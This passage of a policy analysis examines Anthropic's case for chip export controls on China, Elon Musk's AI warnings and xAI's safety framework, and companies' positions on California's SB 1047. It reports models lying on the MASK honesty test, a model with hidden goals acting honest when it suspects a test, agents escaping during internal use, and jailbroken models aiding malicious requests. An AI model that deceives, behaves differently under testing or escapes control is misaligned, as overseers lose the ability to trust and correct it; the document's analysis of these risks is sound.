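2. Building it will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
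3. China cannot make enough good chips in that time, so it needs American ones.
4. A country that has such AI while its rivals do not could gain a lasting military lead, because AI can help to build still better AI. If China has it too, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and pull ahead.
5. Well-enforced export controls can stop purchases on this scale.

Amodei concluded that the United States should withhold the chips. He wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sent to the Commerce Department in April 2025, makes the stronger claim that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage."

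Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, describes the harm in more detail. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace those people. China already exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House left out most of these steps. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding still thinks it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

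R1 seemed to undermine the second premise, since DeepSeek had apparently built a strong model cheaply. Amodei answered that the cost of a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that companies spend the savings on stronger models. A developer with $100 million would spend all of it on a model that would have cost $400 million a year earlier, rather than spend $25 million to match last year's model. By his estimate, DeepSeek's V3, the base of R1, was about as cheap as this trend predicted. The fourfold figure is his own guess, but the reasoning also holds at other rates.

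As the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls, chip controls become less effective, just as a fixed compute threshold does. Controls can therefore only delay China from reaching a particular capability, such as giving real help with a pathogen.

### Time for safety

Besides the threat of a hostile state's power, Amodei described a second scenario in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If the United States and China are level in AI, he argued, neither can pause for safety without falling behind. Opponents of American AI laws say that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, and Amodei called this "absolutely correct." He saw export controls as a way to avoid this. If they gave the United States a two-year lead, it could use six months of it to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

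An American lead helps in both scenarios because it protects against Chinese power and gives American developers time. Anthropic's May paper adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

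The two scenarios have conflicting implications for how fast to develop AI. In the first, a temporary lead becomes permanent because AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That process is also the most likely to end in a loss of control, so a government trying to secure its lead would want to hurry through a stage where the second scenario is a reason for caution. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some acceleration would be necessary and that it would leave less time to be careful.

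The lead is also too small to use up on safety work. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead, so a six-month safety effort could take most or all of that lead. The controls also don't require American companies to use the time for safety. Amodei's answer was that a law can bind all of them at once, but in 2025 Anthropic was asking Congress only for transparency rules, which could not have made any company wait.

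Ding argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if governments later want to verify an agreement through features built into the chips. China would be less likely to accept such features from a country that had cut off its supply, and chips it designed itself would not contain them. Controls also do not provide ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks, and RAND's modelling of the race towards AGI found that incentives will favour acceleration until these exist.

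Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most promising when the United States has a large lead. In 2025, Amodei expected little from them. He imagined agreements that might make things 10% safer, and thought only compelling evidence of danger could persuade two rival powers to pause. Anthropic has published nothing that settles whether a large US lead would make China's leaders more willing to negotiate or more determined to catch up.

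### Whether the controls work

Anthropic's papers contain most of the numbers in this debate, drawn from outside analysts, prosecutors and the press.

| Measure | Figure | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power used for training, since late 2021 | Fivefold for American developers, threefold for Chinese ones | Chinese growth slowed before the first major chip controls, in October 2022 |
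| Huawei's output of AI computing power | 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | A forecast based on the two companies' plans |
| Huawei's production quality | About 20% of its Ascend 910B chips free of defects | Anthropic expects this to improve |
| Huawei's energy efficiency | The Ascend 910C does half as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 | China has plenty of cheap electricity |
| Smuggling | $2.5 billion worth of servers in one criminal case | These are charges, and nobody knows how many cases go undetected |
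| Lead of American models | At least several months | Much smaller than the gap in chips |

The evidence for the third premise is good. Huawei is far behind, and DeepSeek's founder has named the chip embargo as a constraint. It is harder to show that controls slow Chinese AI, because the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *2028* attributes the smaller gap in models to smuggling, computing power rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), in this case through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If that is right, stricter enforcement should widen the gap in models. But the smaller gap could also mean that computing power matters less than Anthropic believes. Only two months after the paper, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier.

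Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, responds to such doubts in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* by asking where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy. China would presumably be further ahead, but nobody can measure by how much.

Anthropic hopes stricter controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study's estimate that the United States would then have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with an eleventh of the computing power would match today's best models in about 21 months. This rough calculation assumes China's supply stays fixed, so the real delay would probably be shorter. A lead of that length is plausible, though somewhat optimistic.

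Amodei never claimed that export controls could stop all chip smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some smuggled, some bought before a ban and some still legal to sell. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone the $100 billion that millions of chips might cost. The $2.5 billion case falls between the first two figures. At the price Anthropic gives for Nvidia's H100, it would cover about 100,000 chips at most, which is a serious leak but far short of millions.

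**Rented chips** may be the larger gap in the controls. Export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. *2028* cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. Amodei was not very worried about remote access in early 2025, because the United States can cut off a rented chip at any time. By 2026 Anthropic listed remote access among the main loopholes. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, had told a House committee that the controls would work only if the government closed such gaps.

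American policy has meanwhile changed direction several times:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, the three-tier system that OpenAI later proposed to loosen.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.
- In May it dropped the diffusion rule, and in July it agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales.
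- In December 2025 it agreed to the sales of the stronger H200, with a 25% share for the government.
- In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its interim rule on rented chips.

The H20 ban that Anthropic had requested lasted only about three months. Anthropic had also wanted to keep and tighten the diffusion rule. In its submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to lower the limit on chips that middle-tier countries could order without review, then 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It also asked for anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries and more money for enforcement.

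Others thought the rule would backfire. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected to complicated limits on about 150 countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that these countries might turn to open models, with China backing open-source development. Neither objection applies to a ban on sales to China itself, which is the best-supported part of Anthropic's position.

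### The dispute with Nvidia

Nvidia's main objection is that each chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. It argues that Chinese companies then write software for Huawei's chips, Huawei earns money for research, and the United States eventually loses the market and its influence. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would end by 2030.

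This reply depends entirely on the first premise. Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to transform armies and economies. If AI takes even ten years to affect national power, Nvidia's long-term objection matters much more and the short-term benefit of the controls shrinks. Ding also mocks Anthropic for moving its deadline from 2026 to 2028, which is a little unfair, since the 2025 forecast was for 2026 or 2027 and the new paper's forecast is that the systems will have arrived by 2028. A more serious weakness in his case is that he says little about AI speeding up its own development, which could make it spread faster than electricity did.

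Anthropic's second reply concerns the longer term. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei exports chips to poorer countries because Chinese developers are using American ones. American chip sales to China would then help Huawei sell abroad. Chinese officials have also urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, which suggests that Beijing wants an independent chip industry whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell.

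Nvidia and some in the administration also argue that selling American chips everywhere builds American influence. Amodei, who considers AI closer to nuclear weapons than to telecommunications, questioned this at Davos in January 2026 (Analytics India Magazine, 2026). In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said the planned H200 sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The comparison is exaggerated, because chips also have many peaceful uses and do nothing until someone trains or runs a model on them.

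Anthropic wants to export American AI to other countries. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. He called two pending export-control bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Coalition members would need to trust Washington with their supply. That same month, an export-control order denied Anthropic's own models to foreign nationals, and Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) describes growing frustration abroad with American technology.

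Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as tall tales. The anecdotes were not good evidence of the scale of smuggling, but the charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers have since made large-scale smuggling hard to dismiss.

### OpenAI and Google

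Anthropic has campaigned for chip controls more consistently than either of the other two companies. In 2025, all three accepted strict limits on exports to China and disagreed mostly about exports to other countries.

| Company | Position | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No H20 or H200 sales to China; tighter limits on middle-tier countries | Competes with Chinese developers; buys chips from opponents of the controls |
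| OpenAI | In 2025, strict limits on China but no caps for a larger top tier; in 2026, stronger controls | Wants customers and data centres in many countries |
| Google | Supports the security aims and more enforcement; objected to the burden on cloud providers | Sells cloud computing abroad and designs its own chips |
| Nvidia | Opposes the bans on sales to China and opposed the diffusion rule | Loses Chinese customers |

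OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's position in its June 2026 blueprint, but its lobbying changed more slowly. Google's objection closely matches its business interests, since a cloud provider has to check who is renting its chips.

### What Anthropic gains and loses

Controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This seems to benefit Anthropic little at present, since Amodei said at Davos that it had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese companies (TBPN Digest, *Dario Amodei at Davos*, 2026). But he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's main competitors are whoever releases strong models, and Chinese developers could release stronger ones with more chips. Controls may also leave more chips for American buyers while supplies are short.

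In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A company that only wanted to weaken its rivals would have had no reason to turn away paying customers, although the policy also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models through distillation.

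Anthropic could oppose Nvidia more easily than most in early 2025, when Amodei described it as using Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. That changed in November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips. Two months later, Amodei criticized a sale that Nvidia wanted and the president had approved, making the comparison with North Korea.

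## Elon Musk's extinction warnings and xAI's conduct

Elon Musk was warning about AI before OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI existed. In 2014 he compared building it to summoning a demon, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. But his company xAI has shown less evidence of safety work than the other three developers, and in August 2025 it broke a limit it had set for itself six days earlier.

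### What Musk says he fears

In 2016 Musk described a scenario to the film-maker Werner Herzog in which an investor tells an AI system to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the system buys shares in defence companies and starts a war. This is misalignment, because the system pursues profit in a way the investor did not intend. Hackett (2016), reporting on Herzog's film for Fortune, noted that Musk was also backing OpenAI, then a non-profit, to develop AI safely. In 2017 Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster forced them to.

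In March 2023, Musk signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. A year later, at the Abundance Summit in Silicon Valley, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20%. Windows Central points out that he did not explain how he arrived at this estimate. In October 2024, he gave a conference in Riyadh the same range for AI going very badly, according to Protothema's *Shocking statement from Musk* (2024). The second estimate covers a broader outcome, since AI could go very badly without killing everyone.

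He also told the summit that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one, and Fortune (2026) describes his vision of the future as consistently utopian, citing his forecast that money will not matter by 2036. Expecting abundance is consistent with seeing a serious chance of extinction, but Musk's numbers imply that safety work is very valuable. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives.

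Musk gave a more concrete example in September 2026, when, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, he said it would be bad if an AI system took control of military systems and ordered a nuclear launch. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and argued that sufficiently advanced models could escape the restrictions people put on them. In this loss-of-control scenario, there are at least three opportunities to intervene: the developer could contain the model, the armed forces could keep it out of their networks, and a launch could require human approval.

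### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Musk's remedy is to build an AI that seeks the truth. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* reports that he compared developing AGI to raising a child with godlike intelligence, who needs to learn values such as honesty and curiosity. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

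The threat model behind this remedy starts with a developer that trains a model to say things it has reason to believe are false, for example to avoid political offence. Musk has often illustrated the danger with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL is ordered to hide a mission's purpose from the crew and kills them. People can no longer correct such a system once it is much more capable than they are, so its values determine what happens to them. Training is therefore the last chance to prevent the harm.

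If this account is right, governments should require honesty tests during training and before internal use. Developers should have to publish the aims of that training and the standing instructions they give their models, and no law should require a model to make false statements. xAI already publishes many of Grok's standing instructions, which is consistent with this argument.

The remedy has serious weaknesses, however. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably curious, honest or safe. A maximally curious AI would also have a reason to seize power, because with more resources it could investigate more. An AI that finds people interesting might keep only a few of them, or experiment on them. A model can also hold accurate beliefs, report them truthfully and still pursue goals that harm people. Truth-seeking does nothing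 to prevent misuse either, because a truthful AI could give a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen.

### From the pause letter to Colossus

Musk was preparing to enter the AI race when he asked other developers to stop. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared. By early May he had announced plans for a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT (Fortune, 2023), and xAI launched publicly in July.

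xAI then built faster than its competitors. It says it built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips there and doubled that number in another 92 days. To get electricity quickly, it ran gas turbines before it had air-quality permits for them, which drew a threat of legal action from the civil rights organisation NAACP. Building a data centre quickly is not unsafe in itself. But a company that can install 100,000 chips in four months can also find the people and money to test a model before release.

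### A limit of one lie in two

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, xAI was one of sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI (2025) issued a draft in February 2025, which covered only models not yet in development and promised an updated version within three months. xAI published the finished version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), in August, six months after the draft. It named two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and set a numerical limit for each.

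To meet the framework's standard for misuse, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework is fairly detailed on this risk. xAI and outside experts identified critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as obtaining restricted supplies or growing a pathogen, and xAI uses filters to block help with those steps.

The loss-of-control criterion required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. Testers first give the model a reason to lie, for instance by casting it as a zoo's marketing assistant and asking whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. They then ask about the same fact neutrally to establish what the model believes. If the first answer contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie.

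AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, argues that this test provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. MASK measures whether a model puts its instructions ahead of honesty. A model with secret goals would probably act honestly whenever it suspected a test, and the mammoth question is easy to recognise as a test. The limit also doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that lied on 49% of the questions and evaded the rest would pass. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%.

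Even as a test of truthfulness alone, the limit is very weak for a company whose founder thinks honesty is the key to survival. In the framework, xAI also treats loss of control with less urgency than Musk does, calling exact scenarios of it "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

Six days after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model that lied on 71.9% of the questions. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the figure but did not mention that it exceeded the limit. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training teaches the model to answer every question that shows no clear intent to do specified kinds of harm. A model that dodges fewer questions has more opportunities to lie. xAI did not consider the result a serious concern for now, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a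 general assistant.

That might be a good reason to set a different limit for programming models, but the framework made no exception for them. The excuse also leaves out the main danger, which is that an agent that writes and runs code is better placed than a chatbot to sabotage a system. The Information reported the breach in the week Newsom signed SB 53, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch accusing xAI of quietly violating its policy.

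A later model, Grok 4 Fast, lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. It therefore met the limit only when it reasoned first.

### Safety documents before and after SB 53

xAI's documentation was poor in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, while also citing an index by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, that found no major developer's safety strategy adequate. The first model card came in August. At about that time xAI said it had blocked help with chemical weapons, but AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. The model soon stopped doing so. xAI also removed the name of the UK's AI Security Institute from the card within two days,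 without announcing the change, but kept the claim that a third party had tested Grok's hacking abilities.

The company's security claims were no more convincing. In its August framework, the company said it could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The same day, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Musk accused an engineer of taking the company's entire code.

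xAI revised its framework just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and again in June.

| Version | What it covers | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Future models only | Example thresholds |
| August 2025 | Misuse and loss of control | Under 1 in 2 lies on MASK; under 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions |
| December 2025 | The same, with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | The same two limits |
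| June 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | None |

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), turned a voluntary limit on its models' lying into one that California could enforce. Half a year later, xAI (2026) published a new framework without the limit. In it, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it gives no figure that outsiders could use to check. xAI has not explained the change, but SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own plans, so a company that had already missed a numerical limit had a clear reason to drop it.

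The later model cards are better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that during training another language model judges the severity of undesirable behaviour, and xAI reduces the reward accordingly. It also reports results on a modified version of MASK, so they are harder to compare with the limit then in force. For the next family of models, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes sections on child safety, self-harm and bias. Five days after the date of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected its MASK results and listed the correction openly.

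### Grok's scandals

Grok's public failures are minor compared with extinction, but they show how much control xAI had over its model. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, it praised Hitler and made antisemitic posts on Musk's social network, X. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* links these posts to a change in Grok's instructions that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A Turkish court ordered a ban on some of Grok's posts the same week.

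The July posts count against the truth-seeking argument, because Grok became less truthful after xAI loosened a constraint that Musk regards as a source of falsehood. Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This behavior, which xAI later stopped by changing the model's instructions, also conflicted with the goal of truth-seeking.

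The most serious scandal began in late December 2025, when X users had Grok alter photographs to undress women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month, and xAI restricted the image tool. This was an ordinary kind of misuse that a basic test before release should have revealed.

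### The EU code and the lawsuits

xAI has chosen carefully which rules to accept. The EU code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI signed only the last, as Chandni Shah of Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company said that it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

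- **OpenAI** announced within a day of the code's publication that it intended to sign, and it signed all three chapters.
- **Anthropic** also signed the whole code, which resembles the transparency rules it was then proposing in the United States.
- **Google** signed all of it, while warning that the Act could slow down AI in Europe.
- **Meta** refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that in its view went beyond the Act.

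The safety chapter requires a company to identify and analyse the risks before each major decision, such as a release, and decide whether they are acceptable. The company may also have to bring in outside evaluators. The AI Act's safety duties bound xAI whether or not it signed the code, but the code seems to have affected xAI's plans, since the four risk categories in the June 2026 framework come directly from the code.

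xAI has fought other rules in court. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems that help to decide on jobs, housing or credit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four arguments in the Colorado case:

- The law violates free speech by compelling some statements and burdening others.
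- It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
- Key terms are too vague.
- It violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

In the complaint, xAI described Grok as designed to answer only to "evidence and reason", without regard to political correctness, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." This position does follow from Musk's threat model, in which making an AI lie is dangerous. But the law is a poor example of a state dictating what a chatbot may say, because it mainly concerns decisions about people, and a bank can correct a biased credit model without training it to deceive anyone.

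The Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit two weeks after it was filed, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the intervention the Trump administration's first use of the courts to limit state regulation of AI.

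### Musk and the Trump administration

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election campaign and then ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, until May 2025. He fell out publicly with Trump over the budget bill the next month, but xAI continued to do business with the government. In July, less than a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine days later Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order used Musk's favourite term for a safe AI, but Trump wanted to keep progressive views out of government software and did not mention extinction.

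The administration and Musk agree about political bias and state anti-discrimination law but disagree about the danger of AI. Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, at about the same time Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. By the end of that month, xAI had signed the voluntary White House accord.

### Rivals as inspectors

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. Musk said the merger would help him put data centres in orbit. It also gave xAI the support of a much larger company that depends heavily on government contracts.

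Musk's main policy proposal since then is for developers to inspect each other's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that Musk wanted leading companies to discuss safety every few weeks and to give competitors a week or two with each new model before release. The government would step in only if a company failed to work on a problem that had come up. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he said in September that three or four Chinese companies should also take part, but that xAI's rivals had not agreed to the plan.

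In peer review, competitors would bring expertise that CAISI struggles to hire and a strong incentive to look for faults. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults and to study each other's unreleased products. A developer that trails the others would learn more than it revealed. Like the tests Hassabis proposed, the reviews would miss a model that escapes during internal use, as OpenAI's agents did. Guarding against Musk's scenario of an AI entering military systems would take monitoring inside the company, which he did not propose.

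The proposal is also weaker than his earlier ones. In 2017 Musk wanted regulators to act before a disaster, in September 2023 he told senators that the industry needed a referee, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047. By 2026 he thought the danger was much closer, but he wanted the government to step in only as a last resort. By then he, like OpenAI, had become a major developer with business before a president who opposed regulation.

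xAI had not joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already share information about threats. Joining would have been an easy first step towards the cooperation Musk wanted.

### Sincerity, rivalry or a gap between Musk and xAI

One reason to think Musk is sincere is that he has been giving these warnings for so long. He was already giving them in 2014, before he had a product competing with OpenAI, and he helped found OpenAI because he feared what other companies would build. In June 2025 he told start-up founders that he had delayed working on AI, then realised it would happen with or without him and preferred to take part rather than watch.

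Musk went further in August 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report by The Information that Musk told staff at Cursor, a programming company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore asks why it matters who builds something nobody can control. Musk's comparison with a child suggests that the first developer could still choose the values of an AI that later escapes control, just as parents influence what kind of adult their child becomes even though they cannot control a grown child.

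That makes the position coherent, but everything then depends on getting those values right during training. A company that believed this should work hard on the problem. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI had only a few safety staff in 2025 and did no safety research.

Rivalry with OpenAI explains some of the timing. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and the 2023 pause would have held OpenAI back while he assembled a competitor, which did not yet have a model. He later sued OpenAI over its move away from non-profit control, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for its assets. But his early warnings came before the rivalry began, so it cannot explain them, and his support for SB 1047 and the EU safety chapter exposed xAI to the same rules as OpenAI. He also told The Economist that he would set aside his differences with Altman if the companies had to talk about safety.

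A difference in views between Musk and xAI's staff would explain why the company calls "speculative" what its founder calls inevitable. Lawyers and safety staff write a framework with regulators in mind, while Musk speaks freely on stage. This would be a better excuse at Google, where Hassabis answers to a parent company with other priorities. Musk, who founded and controls xAI, could have ordered a stricter limit than one lie in two. The best reading of the record is that he sincerely fears the technology but wants xAI to win the race more than he wants it to be careful.

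## Four companies' positions on one bill: California's SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047, a California bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophes of the kind that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk had all warned about. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI opposed it, Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", Anthropic moved from conditional support to cautious approval, and Musk supported it.

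The four positions are not perfectly comparable because the bill's text changed in mid-August. Google's June letter addressed an earlier version. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote on 21 August, after the amendments, and Musk posted his view five days later.

### What the companies argued about

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of such models that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that no model this advanced was yet known to exist, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

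Four other provisions caused most of the dispute:

- **Safety plans.** Developers had to write a "safety and security protocol" and test whether a model could help to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
- **Shutdown.** Developers needed the ability to shut a model down fully before they began to train it, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* shows from the bill's text. In the final version, this applied only to models they directly controlled.
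- **Liability before harm.** In the version before the August amendments, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate plan, even if nobody had been hurt.
- **A new agency.** A Frontier Model Division would write guidance, review developers' certifications and accredit auditors.

The bill did not require developers to get a licence. According to CalMatters, Wiener told a hearing that they would not need the government's permission to develop or release a model. This made the bill milder than the licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

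The companies raised three kinds of objection: that the bill would not reduce the risk, that another level of government should act, and that the bill would cost too much. Only some of these depend on the company's own account of the danger. One test is whether a company that thought AI was harmless would have made the same objection.

### OpenAI and the federal government

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should act instead of California. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. The company argued that federal agencies have the expertise and can deal with other countries, and that states would weaken the federal effort by competing for the same few specialists.

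This objection follows from a threat model, since a company that did not fear AI-assisted weapons would not care who employs the weapons experts. But it applies to only part of the bill, because checking that a developer has a safety plan and can shut down its model requires no secret knowledge. Kwon did not discuss shutdown or loss of control, although one of Altman's examples in the Senate had been a model that copies itself and escapes.

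OpenAI's other objections did not depend on a threat model. It warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and it endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California. Wiener also recalled similar predictions about California's 2018 privacy law, but the companies stayed after it passed.

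The federal alternatives were weak. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order, the companies' voluntary commitments, and three bills in Congress that it supported. The bills dealt with the US AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education, and none would have required a developer to write a safety plan. Wiener pointed out that the Republican platform had promised in July to repeal the executive order. Trump revoked it five months after OpenAI's letter.

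Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI's Kwon did object to enforcement by the state's attorney general and to a proposed Board of Frontier Models. He objected because they were state institutions, not because of what they would do.

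### Google, Meta and who can prevent misuse

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told legislators that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reports that Google also claimed the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

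Google's claim about jurisdictions is purely about cost. Friend's objection seems to be about safety, but it depends on the word "known", and Wiener's bill dealt with catastrophes that had not yet happened. Google DeepMind's own 2025 paper supports taking precautions against severe harm before the evidence is clear, and by that reasoning a safety bill is not at fault for covering such catastrophes. Google already had a safety framework, so the required plan would have cost it little, but the liability could have cost it far more.

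Meta rejected a premise of the whole bill, arguing that it would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent. That argument makes some sense for a company that publishes its models' weights and cannot monitor what people do with them. The trade association NetChoice (2024) went further and dismissed the catastrophic harms the bill aimed to prevent as "theoretical".

Anthropic took the opposite view of developers' responsibility. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them.

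### What Anthropic's amendments removed

Anthropic feared large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and AI systems that act autonomously in destructive ways. It also thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, but it declined to support the bill as it stood in July. It mainly objected to holding companies liable before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency setting standards in such a young field might get them wrong.

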